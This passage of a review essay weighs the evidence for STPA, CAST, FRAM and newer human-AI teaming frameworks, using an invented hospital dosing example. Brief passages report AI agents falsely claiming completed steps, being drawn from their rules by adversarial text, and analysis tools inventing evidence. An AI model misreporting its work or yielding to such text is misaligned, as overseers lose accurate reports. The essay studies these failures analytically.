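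*Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, by vanHoudt and Thomas, reports that the analysis found three ways the software could shut down both engines, and that aircraft with these flaws were already flying. One required two failures with a counter-intuitive combined effect, and another required a single failure that affected several software systems. The third required no failure, only a pilot who moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions.

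The service records contained two matching events. In 2016, such a program caused both engines of an aircraft to flame out, which led only to delays. In 2018 it happened again, and the aircraft was stuck on the runway because the crew could not restart the engines. Maintenance staff could not find the problem because no component had failed.

This is good evidence that STPA can reveal serious flaws that certification has missed, because the events do not depend on anyone's opinion of the method. It is weaker evidence of how often STPA does so. In 2014, after two years of flight testing, an STPA analysis for Rolls-Royce had already found a catastrophic single-failure scenario and 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour in an engine control system of this kind. The participants did not know about the events, but whoever chose the case could have known there was something to find. No other group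 of newcomers spent the same time on the same system with a different method, so some of the benefit may have come from a fresh look by experienced people.

In the survey at the end of the project, every respondent thought that STPA offered a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about automation and human behaviour. 69% of respondents said STPA would catch the automation and human-factors problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, 6% said it would not and 25% gave no answer. These percentages would fit 16 respondents, of whom 11 said yes. Some participants had missed part of the discussion of the accidents, and those who attended already knew what had caused the accidents.

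The survey deserves less weight than the engine case. Its questions covered what STPA adds to current practice but not what STPA misses. Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors. They acknowledge some other limits, including the small number of participants and the lack of a trial on a full certification project.

They also write that a team typically needs a facilitator with years of experience leading large STPA projects, and that success is limited without the right training and facilitation. An organisation should take this advice seriously when it budgets for an analysis. But the advice makes the method harder to test, because a supporter can blame any poor result on the facilitator. It is also hard to reconcile with some of the industry experience they collected. Engineers at BAE, for instance, reported that STPA did not require the extensive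 training that other techniques did.

That experience comes from a table of 60 published evaluations and uses in aviation. In one, the aircraft maker Embraer analysed a smoke control system with STPA and standard methods in parallel, and STPA revealed additional dangerous interactions between components and hidden assumptions about what people would do. Most of the entries are presentations at workshops on STAMP and STPA, where people who tried the method and gave it up are unlikely to speak. But the participants pointed out that a company that uses an unfamiliar method and finds new problems has little reason to tell its regulator, so some successes probably remain unpublished too.

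### What a long list costs

Google's pilot study suggests that an analysis need not be expensive. Falzone and Thomas published details of it in 2021, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) summarises them. Two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of a service and found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If both worked half-time, the analysis took five person-months, which costs little compared with four major incidents at a large company.

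The estimate depends on judgement and assumes that Google would have corrected the defects in time. The findings that mattered are also easier to identify after the incidents than beforehand, when the engineers would have had to pick them out from everything else on the list.

That list can be long. A 2025 study of an electric vertical-takeoff aircraft produced 317 unsafe control actions and 432 requirements. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the requirements once would take 108 hours, or almost three working weeks. Requirements can also interfere with one another, as they did in the hospital, where R-1 kept the agent waiting for a late result and made R-2 necessary. The 432 requirements form 93,096 pairs, too many for any team to discuss, so designers have to group the requirements by the part of the system they affect. STPA doesn't provide probabilities to help them decide where to begin.

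The number of findings is a poor measure of a method because it depends partly on how finely the analyst divides commands and contexts. A fairer measure has to account for the real dangers an analyst misses and the findings that turn out not to be dangers.

### How researchers score an analysis

Researchers have borrowed such a measure from signal detection theory, which began with problems such as recognising aircraft on radar. In a hypothetical example, the hospital gives an analyst a list of 40 ways a patient might receive the wrong dose. Experts have already judged 18 to be real dangers and 22 not to be. The analyst marks 20 as real dangers without knowing the experts' verdict.

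| | Experts: a real danger | Experts: not a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst marks it | 12 hits | 8 false alarms |
| Analyst does not mark it | 6 misses | 14 correct rejections |

The hit rate is 12/18, or 67%, and the false alarm rate is 8/22, or 36%. Neither is enough alone, since an analyst who marked all 40 items would have a perfect hit rate. The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four numbers. If H stands for hits, F for false alarms, M for misses and C for correct rejections, it is

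(H × C − F × M) / √((H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M))

Here the formula gives (12 × 14 − 8 × 6) / √(20 × 18 × 22 × 20) = 120 / 398, or about 0.30. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relationship between the two sets of answers, and −1 means the analyst was wrong about everything. The researchers who ran the tests described below call 0.2 weak, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 strong. The formula can also measure agreement between two analysts if one analyst's answers replace the experts' list.

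A weakness of the coefficient for hazard analysis is that it rises with the number of correct rejections. If 100 absurd items were added to the hospital's list and the experts and the analyst rejected them all, correct rejections would rise from 14 to 114 and the score from 0.30 to 0.57, although the analyst would have found no more hazards. In ordinary work, the analyst has no list to choose from, so nobody can count the items the analyst correctly left out. Researchers therefore have to decide what the alternatives were, and the score partly depends on that decision.

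### Do analysts agree?

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) compares CAST with two other ways of studying an accident. In AcciMap, which goes back to Rasmussen, the analyst arranges causes by level, from equipment up to government, and draws lines between related ones. In the newer AcciNet, the analyst attaches causes to a network of the tasks that people and machines carry out.

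Forty-three people who worked in safety or human factors came to the first workshop, and 30 of them provided complete analyses both then and four weeks later. They practised on the capsizing of the ferry at Zeebrugge, then worked alone for an hour with each method to analyse the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

The researchers supplied the causes (37 for AcciMap, 17 for CAST and 35 for AcciNet), so participants did not have to find any. Participants placed each cause in the part of the system where it belonged. They also classified each cause when using CAST and AcciNet, and drew the links between causes when using AcciMap. The table gives the resulting Matthews coefficients. Scores for the same analyst are averages over all 30 participants, while scores for different analysts are medians of comparisons among 10 of the more experienced participants.

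| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart | Different analysts |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

None of the methods scores close to 0.8. Oddly, analysts using CAST agreed with their colleagues about as well as with their own work from a month before. If each analyst had a settled personal way of using CAST, agreement with their own earlier work should be clearly higher. The comparison is rough because the two groups are not identical, but it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the same person applying categories differently on different days.

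Participants who repeated an analysis were more consistent in placing causes than in classifying or linking them. With CAST, they put 66% of the causes in the same place but gave only 43% the same classification. With AcciMap, they put 76% at the same level but redrew only 36% of the lines between them. Different analysts typically agreed on 27% of the lines.

How much this disagreement matters depends on how people use the findings. If a patient in the invented hospital died after an overdose, one investigator might classify the late blood result as delayed feedback and another as a false process model. Both would probably recommend that the agent wait for the blood result. Disagreement over AcciMap's lines is more serious, because managers use them to see which other problems a change would affect.

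Analysts agreed more when using CAST than when using the other methods, but this difference is less certain than it looks. The researchers compared each of the 10 analysts with the other nine, giving 90 comparisons per method. But the coefficient is the same whichever analyst comes first, so these are 45 pairs counted twice, all from the same 10 people. A statistical test that treats them as 90 separate observations overstates the certainty of the difference. CAST's shorter list of causes may also have made it easier.

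Agreement would probably be lower in a real investigation. The researchers gave the participants a finished control structure as well as the causes, and they acknowledge that scores would have been lower if people had built their own. But the participants had only six hours of training, and only two of the 30 rated their own expertise in CAST as medium or high, although the researchers call them expert analysts. People who use the method every year might do better.

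*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol, in which the analysts chose the causes themselves. The causes overlapped by 65% where the analysts had used STAMP and by 38% where they had used AcciMap. With only four analyses, one unusual analyst could change either figure considerably, but the later experiment also found more agreement with STAMP than with AcciMap. In another comparison, three teams used AcciMap on the same healthcare case and drew 15, 31 and 21 links between causes.

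Filho and colleagues also compared results across the two methods and found an overlap of only 8%, which they treated as a measure of validity. That interpretation is harsh, because two methods can lead people to different causes that are equally real. Still, the figure shows that the choice of method can affect the findings more than the choice of analyst.

For STPA, Thomas and Van Houdt report, without giving scores, that practitioners with standard training consistently found the flaws in the engine control system when others later used it as a case study. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested STPA more formally, along with two other methods, in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*. In EAST-BL (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links), the analyst breaks links in a network of tasks and communication and works out what would happen.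 In Net-HARMS (Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System), the analyst looks for risks in each task and then for new ones that arise when those risks interact.

STPA identified the most risks. But all three methods had weak to moderate results, both when analysts repeated their work and when Hulme and colleagues checked it against an expert standard, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant. The study therefore does not show that STPA's longer list was more accurate. It also did not test whether analysts agreed with one another, only whether they could repeat their own work, so the scores for CAST remain the better guide to how much two users of a STAMP method may differ.

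### Is an expert's list a fair standard?

Researchers usually measure an analysis's accuracy by comparing it with experts' analysis of the same case. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues did this for AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (2021). All three methods had moderate scores, which the researchers considered unsatisfactory.

However, an expert list can be incomplete. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared the results of two groups of participants with an analysis that Dallat and Salmon had prepared and other specialists had reviewed. Individual participants did poorly, but when specialists examined the false alarms (risks missing from the expert analysis), they found that these might be credible risks.

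Such a revision can change a score greatly. Suppose the experts in the hospital example reconsider the analyst's eight false alarms and decide that four are real dangers. The analyst now has 16 hits and four false alarms, and the coefficient rises from 0.30 to 0.50 even though the analysis is the same. An expert who had never seen the hospital on a busy day might well leave out the late blood result, and the one analyst who found it would score lower for including it.

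These scores are best read as a measure of how closely ordinary users' work matches an expert's. They do not measure how many real dangers the expert missed. They are still useful to an organisation that sends its staff on a short course and hopes for something like the expert's result. A low score means that the organisation should not rely on one newly trained person.

Dallat and colleagues found that pooling the analyses within each group significantly improved the match with the expert analysis. Hulme also reports weak to moderate scores for the method in *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, so the gain from pooling is useful.

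An invented example shows why pooling analysts' findings catches more real dangers but also lets in more spurious ones. Three analysts independently review a list of 20 real dangers and 20 spurious ones. Each analyst has a 50% chance of marking any given real danger and a 20% chance of marking any given spurious one.

| Which items the team keeps | Real dangers | Spurious dangers | Matthews coefficient |
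|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst's list | 10 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Everything that any of the three marked | 17.5 | 9.8 | 0.42 |
| Only what at least two of the three marked | 10 | 2.1 | 0.43 |

The last two rows have almost the same score, but a hospital should much prefer the middle row, which includes seven or eight more real dangers and about eight more spurious ones. The scores are similar because the coefficient treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but in safety work a miss can kill someone, while a false alarm takes some time to read. That reading time does grow with the size of the analysis. The researchers who tested CAST warn that combining unreliable analyses multiplies false alarms as well as hits, so a team with 432 requirements has reason to worry.

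Pooling also helps less if the analysts share a wrong assumption. Three engineers who all assume that laboratory results arrive before noon will all miss the scenario in which the results arrive later. The hospital would do better to include a nurse or someone from the laboratory.

Researchers can also test an analysis against what actually happens. In *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022) noted a lack of formal tests of FRAM's reliability and validity, so they compared an existing FRAM model of overtaking with how people drove in a simulator. The model had limited predictive ability and did not carry over to changed conditions without adjustment.

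Grabbe and colleagues also point out that only an instantiation can be right or wrong in this sense, because a general FRAM model does not specify which functions will connect, or in what order. They conclude that their approach is better suited to calibrating a model than to validating it. The result covers only one model and one driving task, and they acknowledge several methodological limitations, but it gives analysts a reason to check a FRAM model against observations before using it to make predictions.

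### Language models as analysts

A language model could serve as a cheap extra analyst, or write a draft for people to correct. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that such a draft can narrow people's thinking. The "shadow" consists of the dangers that people fail to consider because of what the language model has shown them. This is a theory with a mathematical model, and its central estimates do not come from measurements.

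Siddique describes four ways a model's draft can cause engineers to miss hazards. In the hospital, a draft that focused on software errors would lead an engineer to look for more software errors rather than problems with the laboratory's timetable. Checking the draft would leave the engineer less time to look for what it omits, and Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60 to 70% of their effort on such checking. An engineer who thought of the late result might drop it, assuming that a model with so much knowledge would have included it. And managers who saw a draft appear within minutes might allow less time for the whole analysis.

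The effects depend on how people and the model divide the work.

| Arrangement | Mechanisms that remain |
|---|---|
| People review the model's draft | All four |
| People and the model work separately, and a lead analyst combines the results | Time pressure |
| People do the analysis, and the model only formats it and checks references | None, if the division holds |
| People finish an analysis and then ask the model what is missing | Self-doubt and time pressure |

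Siddique argues that the four mechanisms multiply and so do far more damage than the sum of their separate effects. But multiplying reductions does less damage than adding them. If each mechanism removed 20% of an engineer's ability to find dangers, multiplying would leave 0.8⁴, or 41%, of that ability, while adding would leave 20%. The claim therefore depends on a further assumption, such as Siddique's suggestion that time pressure strengthens the other three mechanisms.

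The case for working separately is stronger. Suppose people alone would find 60% of the hazards and the model 50%, independently of each other. Working separately, they would find 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. If reading the model's draft first cut the people's share to 30%, the total would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%, still slightly better than the 60% people would find without the model. The draft would leave the hospital worse off than having no model only if it cut the people's share below 20%. Nobody has measured how far the share falls in real hazard analyses.

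Siddique collects other researchers' measurements of parts of the problem. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a language model's responses for a hazard analysis. Charalampidou and colleagues found that about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA needed expert correction. These figures concern earlier models and may not apply to current ones. In a study of 758 consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the model's abilities. This supports Siddique's concern that AI assistance can do harm, although the consultants were not looking for hazards.

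Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) report experiments on their own tool, Constitutional Meta-STPA, in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*. One of them, Cody Fleming, also developed STECA. The team is concerned that engineers use language models to analyse aircraft and infusion pumps without analysing the tool itself, which might cite a standard that does not exist or leave no record of which model wrote what.

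The tool creates an empty slot for every controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must either fill it or explain why it does not apply. This prevents the common weakness of leaving out a type. The model can still miss a controller or a context, because it writes the control structure freely. If that structure is wrong, the tool creates a full set of slots for the wrong system.

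Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to this class of tools and turned the results into 29 rules. Twenty-one govern what the tool writes, for example by forbidding it to invent evidence. The other eight govern the system around it, for example by requiring a log of every request to the model.

- On 20 adversarial test prompts that they had not used to write the rules, the 21 rules for writing raised the tool's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no such difference.
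- When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of strong models produced 18 of the 21 rules for writing and all eight of the others. A weaker pair produced 12 and three.
- Models from five vendors listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

The first result is encouraging, but it concerns how the tool behaves when someone tries to mislead it, not how many hazards it finds. The second experiment was partly circular because the tool had the rules in its instructions. Tetteh and colleagues checked for this problem by varying only the instructions. The version with no rules mentioned the most dangers of the kind that the eight governance rules address, so the models were not merely repeating what they had read. The researchers also report that an earlier result, in which the full set of rules seemed to produce complete coverage, disappeared when they repeated the test under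 controlled conditions.

Tetteh and colleagues' work on comparing models also shows that measured agreement depends heavily on what counts as the same finding. An early version of their tool compared items by their labels and reported 100% disagreement between models that merely used different names for the same controllers. They replaced this with a comparison of the words in each item, but a method that compares meanings found 43 to 61 percentage points more agreement than the word comparison did. Researchers who compare human analysts face the same difficulty, since they must decide whether "the result is late" and "the agent uses old data" are the same hazard.

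The hospital could therefore have a model analyse the dosing system separately and add its findings to the staff's. The staff should finish their own list before they see the model's findings.

### From findings to fewer accidents

None of these tests followed organisations over time and counted their accidents. The engine control case comes closest to linking an analysis to an event. The changes made after the second double shutdown included new procedures, new requirements and a software correction. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, these matched what STPA had produced for an equivalent system years before. The manufacturer might have prevented the event by doing such an analysis earlier and acting on it.

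The evidence on outcomes is no better for Safety-II, and serious accidents are too rare in most industries to show quickly whether a method reduces them. Organisations can more quickly measure intermediate results, such as how many findings lead to design changes and how many serious flaws appear later despite the analysis.

STPA has meanwhile gained official recognition. AIR6913 covers its use for civil aircraft, and Embraer has won acceptance for STPA as an alternative way to comply with an aviation security standard. Users had downloaded the *STPA Handbook* 220,000 times by the time of the regulators' evaluation. The downloads show that many engineers expect the method to help them, which is a reason to test it properly. In 2024 the FAA still had no guidance for companies that wanted to base a submission on STPA, and no specific criteria for its own staff to judge one.

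## What do newer frameworks for human-agent systems propose?

While some researchers test STPA, CAST and FRAM, others have proposed new frameworks for people who work with increasingly autonomous machines. Five of these, all from 2025 or 2026, address problems that also arise in the invented hospital, such as a pharmacist trusting a wrong proposal. Only the joint activity approach has been tried on technologies that people could use as they normally would.

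| Proposal | What goes in | What comes out | Trials so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint activity design and testing | A machine's display, and cases in which the machine is right or wrong | Ratings of the design, and a measure of how well people and machine perform together | Technologies in normal use, and a simulated nursing task |
| Joint human-AI reliability | The hazards that a person and an AI each miss | The share of hazards that both miss | None |
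| Resilience metrics for embodied agents | Records of an agent's work under increasing disturbance | The amount of disturbance the agent can take | Simulated household tasks |
| Taxonomy for validating agentic systems | Published research on testing and assurance | A map of which concerns have evidence behind them | None; the case studies are constructed |
| System-theoretic process design | A plan of how the system should operate | Permitted states for each situation, and checks during operation | None; past accidents serve as illustrations |

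### Designing a machine as a teammate

Joint activity is work that more than one agent, human or machine, contributes to. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers 14 rules of thumb for designing the machine's side of it. The rules come from a review of 120 articles and are grouped by five things a team has to do: notice events, make sense of them, adapt, look at a situation from different perspectives, and coordinate.

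These heuristics are more about whether a person can work with the machine when it is wrong, whereas ordinary usability guidelines help a designer make a screen easy to use. The machine should be observable, with a display that shows which data it has, how it turned them into its output and which mode it is in. It should be predictable enough for people to plan around what it will do next. It should also be directable, meaning that people can take full control and have time to do so. Jalaeian and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a failure of directability. Its automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to regain control, and 346 people died in two crashes.

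The most demanding heuristic concerns errors that the machine cannot detect. Because the machine can't report these errors, the display has to show its output next to other information that could help a person notice them. For example, a marathon runner's low resting heart rate may repeatedly set off a hospital alarm. A nurse who sees the patient's normal rate beside the current one can tell that the alarm threshold is wrong for this patient. In the invented hospital, the display would have to show the date of the blood sample beside the proposed dose.

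Designers should also choose the least assertive form of help that works, because a forceful message does more damage when it is wrong. Jalaeian and colleagues rank the options from least to most assertive: displaying information, highlighting it, recommending something, interrupting the user, imposing a hard stop and taking over. Any software that draws an inference counts as at least moderately assertive. The hospital's agent recommends doses, but under R-1 it withholds a dose until the day's result arrives. If the pharmacist cannot override this, R-1 turns a recommendation into a hard stop, which an analyst who derived the requirement from STPA might not have noticed.

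An evaluator tries out a technology, rates it on each heuristic from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied) and writes a short reason. Eight practitioners tried an early version of the heuristics on five designs. Thirteen others, with one to 25 years of experience, then each used a revised version on two technologies, and their comments led to more wording changes. Jalaeian and colleagues don't report how closely the evaluators' ratings agreed or whether higher-rated designs led to better work, and they say the heuristics still need empirical evaluation.

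The heuristics can also conflict, and the ratings don't show which should take priority. A display should organise data without reducing them, but a pharmacist with 72 seconds may need less on the screen. An override would earn the hospital a good rating for deferring to people, but a pharmacist hurrying through a queue could use it to release a dose that the agent was right to hold. The hospital would have to test whether the override makes patients safer, because that depends on how pharmacists use it.

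### Testing people and AI together

Morey, Rayo and David Woods have run this kind of test with nurses and published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), from the Ohio State research institute TDAI, describes the study as one of the largest human-subject experiments in this area. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) gives the main figures.

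The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each worked through ten historical patient cases in a simulated remote-monitoring task and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would soon need emergency care. They always saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied the help from the AI:

- no help;
- a prediction, as a percentage, that the patient would need emergency care;
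- notes marking the data relevant to the patient's condition;
- both the prediction and the notes.

Good performance meant high concern for the emergency patients and low concern for the others. More accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60%. When the algorithm was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%.

Ohio State University does not define the scale, but a fall of more than 100% would make sense if performance is the difference between the average ratings for emergency patients and for other patients. For example, if participants without AI rated emergency patients 7 and other patients 4, the difference would be 3. A fall of 100% would reduce it to zero, and a larger fall would mean that participants worried more about the patients who were not in danger.

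The notes had very little influence, even when the data in them did not support the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". This supports the advice to keep machines unassertive, but is less encouraging for designers who hope to make a machine safe by having it explain itself. If the hospital's agent displayed "usual dose" in bold, putting a sample date beside it in ordinary type might do little good.

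Nurses can still benefit from AI if its predictions are rarely enough badly wrong. If an accurate prediction improves performance by 55% and a badly wrong one reduces it by 100%, the gains and losses balance when about 35% of predictions are badly wrong (0.55 × 0.65 ≈ 1 × 0.35). Below that rate, nurses would do better on average with the algorithm. But the average treats all changes in performance as equally important, and a missed emergency can kill a patient, while a slightly more accurate rating of a stable patient may change nothing.

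The experiment is strong evidence that people can follow a wrong prediction even with contrary evidence in front of them. It is weaker evidence about experienced staff, because only 12 participants were licensed nurses and most of the students were undergraduates, who joined through a course activity. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but working through ten cases on a screen is very different from working a shift on a ward. The experiment also compared kinds of AI help rather than designs that follow or break the 14 heuristics, so it is better evidence that such heuristics are needed than that they work.

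The team has been developing what it calls Joint Activity Testing since 2020. It concludes that evaluators should measure people and AI together and include cases in which the AI does well, moderately and badly. The hospital could give pharmacists two hours to review 100 prepared proposals, including a few with wrong doses based on old blood results, and repeat the exercise without the agent. Asking the pharmacists whether the agent helped would not be enough. In a study by the nonprofit METR, mentioned in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed that they had been 20% faster.

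### How often do both miss the same hazard?

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that an AI that is often wrong can still be useful if it catches what people overlook. The paper criticizes LabSafety Bench, a test of how well language models identify hazards in scientific laboratories. The test's creators judged current models unsafe for laboratory use because none scored above 70%. Radpour replies that a laboratory would use a model alongside a researcher, who also overlooks things, and that safety depends on how many hazards both of them miss.

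If a person and an AI make independent errors, the share of hazards that both miss is the product of the shares that each misses. A person who misses 20% and an AI that misses 30% would both miss 6%. If the AI misses 40%, the figure rises to 8%. For a tired person on a night shift who misses half of all hazards, an AI that misses 30% would cut the share that goes unnoticed from 50% to 15%.

These gains depend on the person and the AI missing hazards independently. The next table shows possible outcomes for 1,000 hazards if, in every case, the person misses 200 and the AI misses 300. The last column gives the Matthews coefficient, which here measures how far the two sets of misses coincide.

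| Of the person's 200 misses, the AI also misses | Share of all hazards that both miss | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −0.33 |
| 60 (independent errors) | 6% | 0 |
| 120 | 12% | 0.33 |
| 200 | 20% | 0.76 |

In the last row, the AI finds nothing that the person missed, so it adds nothing as a safety check. Even a coefficient of 0.33 doubles the number of hazards that get through. But a developer who tested the person and the AI separately would get the same scores, 80% and 70%, in every row. To distinguish the rows, the developer would have to test both on the same hazards and record which ones each missed.

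The test also needs more than 30 known hazards. With 30, the hospital should expect about two double misses if the errors are independent and between three and four in the 12% row, a difference too small to detect.

Radpour expects the errors of people and AI to be largely unrelated when the AI only advises, because a language model doesn't get tired or grow used to bad practice. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. It describes an AI counterpart for each of the "dirty dozen", a list of 12 common causes of human error. The counterpart of fatigue is being given more material than the agent can process, and the counterpart of distraction is text that draws the agent's attention away from its rules. Under something like pressure to report success, an agent may claim to have finished five steps after completing two.

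These are analogies, and similar causes need not produce errors in the same cases. A pharmacist may make mistakes when tired at the end of a shift, while an agent may lose track of an unusually long patient record at any hour. The stronger reason to expect overlap is that people and AI often rely on the same information. On the hospital's busy day, the agent and the pharmacist both use the old blood result, so they are likely to be wrong about the same patient.

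People's errors can also change once they see what the AI proposes. In the nurse experiment, participants followed the AI even though it only advised them. Suppose that the hospital's pharmacist would miss 20% of wrong doses when working alone, and the agent misses 30%. If the pharmacist, reassured by the agent, overlooks 80% of the wrong doses that the agent missed, 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% get past both. This exceeds the apparent limit of 20%, the share the pharmacist would miss alone, because that limit assumes that the AI does not affect the person's judgement.

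A correct warning helps only if someone acts on it. If errors are independent, the person misses 20% of all hazards, and the AI catches 14 of those 20 percentage points. If the person ignores half of the AI's warnings about these hazards, 13% of all hazards still get through: the 6% that both miss and the 7% that the person ignores. Radpour recognises that errors may be correlated and that people may not act on warnings, and calls uncritical deference the most dangerous case. He wants benchmarks to measure joint detection, the correlation between errors and how far people act on the AI's prompts.

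Radpour cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, but offers no new data. Nobody has yet tried the proposed benchmark on a working system. Radpour also treats false alarms as a nuisance rather than a danger. That may be fair in a laboratory, where a researcher can stop and look again, but in the hospital a false alarm could hold back a dose that a patient needs (H-2).

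### How much disturbance can an agent take?

A miss rate describes performance under one set of conditions. As conditions get harder, the rate may stay level for a while and then rise sharply. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) proposes metrics for this change in embodied agents, which act on the physical world, usually through a robot. The metrics adapt ideas from David Woods, including graceful extensibility.

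Operational margin is the distance between an agent's performance and the minimum that its designers will accept. Stress capacity is the highest level of stress at which the margin is not below zero. The pharmacist provides a simple example. With 7,200 seconds for n proposals and a minimum of 60 seconds each, the margin is

(7,200 / n) / 60 − 1 = 120/n − 1

The margin is 1 on a normal day, with 60 proposals, and 0.2 on a busy day. It reaches zero at 120 proposals, the pharmacist's stress capacity. On a busy day, R-1 can halve the pharmacist's time, which reduces that capacity to 60.

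For embodied agents, the margin combines five quantities: progress on the task, the share of required conditions met, the extra effort needed to recover from disturbances, stability when conditions change slightly, and violations of safety limits. The evaluator divides each quantity by its threshold, or the threshold by the quantity where less is better, so that 1 means just acceptable and a higher number is better. To keep good runs from hiding bad ones, the evaluator takes values from the worse end of the results. Stress, written λ, runs from 0 to 1. If r₁ to r_K are the K lowest ratios at a given level of stress, then

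M(λ) = (r₁ + … + r_K)/K − 1

and stress capacity is the largest λ for which M(λ) is at least zero.

The researchers applied the metrics to ten methods of controlling an agent in 400 simulated household tasks, such as finding an object and carrying it to another room. They disturbed the physical surroundings, the objects and the wording of the instructions. In the table below, recovery cost is the extra thinking, movement and risk an agent needed to get back on course, compared with undisturbed runs.

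| Method | Success rate | Recovery cost | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.85 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.66 |
| SMART-LLM | 55.7% | 28.2 | 0.40 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.21 |
| CycleVLA | 22.2% | 35.5 | 0.72 |

CoPAL and Reflexion succeeded about equally often, but Reflexion's recovery cost was almost five times as high. Someone sharing a kitchen with the two robots would notice this difference, but the success rate doesn't show it. Stress capacity can also mislead a buyer who looks at it alone. CycleVLA has one of the higher values, but it succeeded in fewer than one task in four.

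The researchers also used the metrics to improve an agent, but each change they tried involved a trade-off. Extra guidance after failures cut the recovery cost from 59.1 to 33.7, but the share of each task that the agent completed fell from 0.887 to 0.819. A change that helped under high stress raised completion from 0.833 to 0.917 but almost tripled the recovery cost. A third change, meant to make the agent more stable, improved step-by-step stability by about 20% but the main stability measure by only 0.24%, and it lowered completion from 0.903 to 0.750.

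For safety work, the averaging in the formula is a serious flaw. If the three lowest ratios are 0.8 for safety violations, 1.1 for progress and 1.2 for recovery, their average is 1.03. The margin is then positive, and the stress level counts as acceptable even though the agent has broken its safety limit. The framework includes a stricter check on single runs, which uses only the lowest ratio and would give −0.2, but stress capacity depends on the average. The definition also ignores gaps, so if the margin were negative at a stress of 0.4 and positive again at 0.6, the capacity would still be at least 0.6. A hospital adopting the idea should treat each safety limit separately and stop at the first level of stress that breaks one.

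All the tests took place in simulation, and the researchers leave tests on physical robots to future work. A language model judged part of the agents' performance, so its mistakes affect the scores. The metrics also describe only the agent, but in the hospital the pharmacist reaches capacity first, because the agent can propose 150 doses as easily as 60.

### What evidence would justify trusting an agent?

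A hospital with good ratings, a low joint miss rate and a known stress capacity would still have to decide whether it had enough evidence. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to organise that decision, starting from five ways AI agents violate the assumptions behind simple software tests.

| What simple tests assume | How agents differ |
|---|---|
| The same test gives the same result | The same starting point can lead to different actions |
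| Tests of components and some of their interactions are enough | Failures often come from the way planning, memory, tools and people combine |
| Requirements are explicit | Goals such as "escalate appropriately" depend on the context |
| Testers can keep conditions stable | Data, outside services and people's responses keep changing |
| A system that was correct at launch stays correct | Behaviour can drift as memory, software and working habits change |

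A literature review screened 4,767 records from five databases and classified the 262 papers that met its criteria. It organises the evidence into five dimensions of concern: behaviour, safety, validity over time, regulation, and interaction between several agents. It concludes that testers have to judge whole sequences of actions in realistic conditions.

Of these, 105 dealt mainly with behaviour and only 14 with validity over time. If this count is representative, researchers have given little attention to tests that go out of date, as the catalyst test at Moerdijk did. In the hospital, a test from January might no longer apply in June if the laboratory had changed its equipment or pharmacists had started checking fewer doses.

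An analyst who knows STPA will find the argument about components familiar. The more useful additions are a reminder that evidence goes out of date and a separate dimension for what a regulator could audit. Mirto and colleagues think these two dimensions distinguish their taxonomy from other surveys of AI agents. For future work, they recommend measures including explicit limits on an agent's autonomy and monitoring while it runs.

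The counts measure how much research has been published, not how good it is. One reviewer did all the screening. IEEE Xplore supplied about half of the records that came from a single database, and the search there used terms chosen for particular dimensions, so the search and the categories are not independent. Almost 80% of the papers date from 2025 or 2026, so the balance could soon change.

Mirto and colleagues are unusually clear about such limits. They state that only the counts follow directly from the literature, and that the dimensions are their own construction and overlap. They also state that their three case studies, on medical care, industry and transport, contain invented defects and are not empirical evidence. They did not use the taxonomy to assess a working system. The taxonomy could show the hospital that it has no evidence about changes over time, but the hospital would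 need another method to discover that the laboratory's results arrive after noon.

### Checking assumptions during operation

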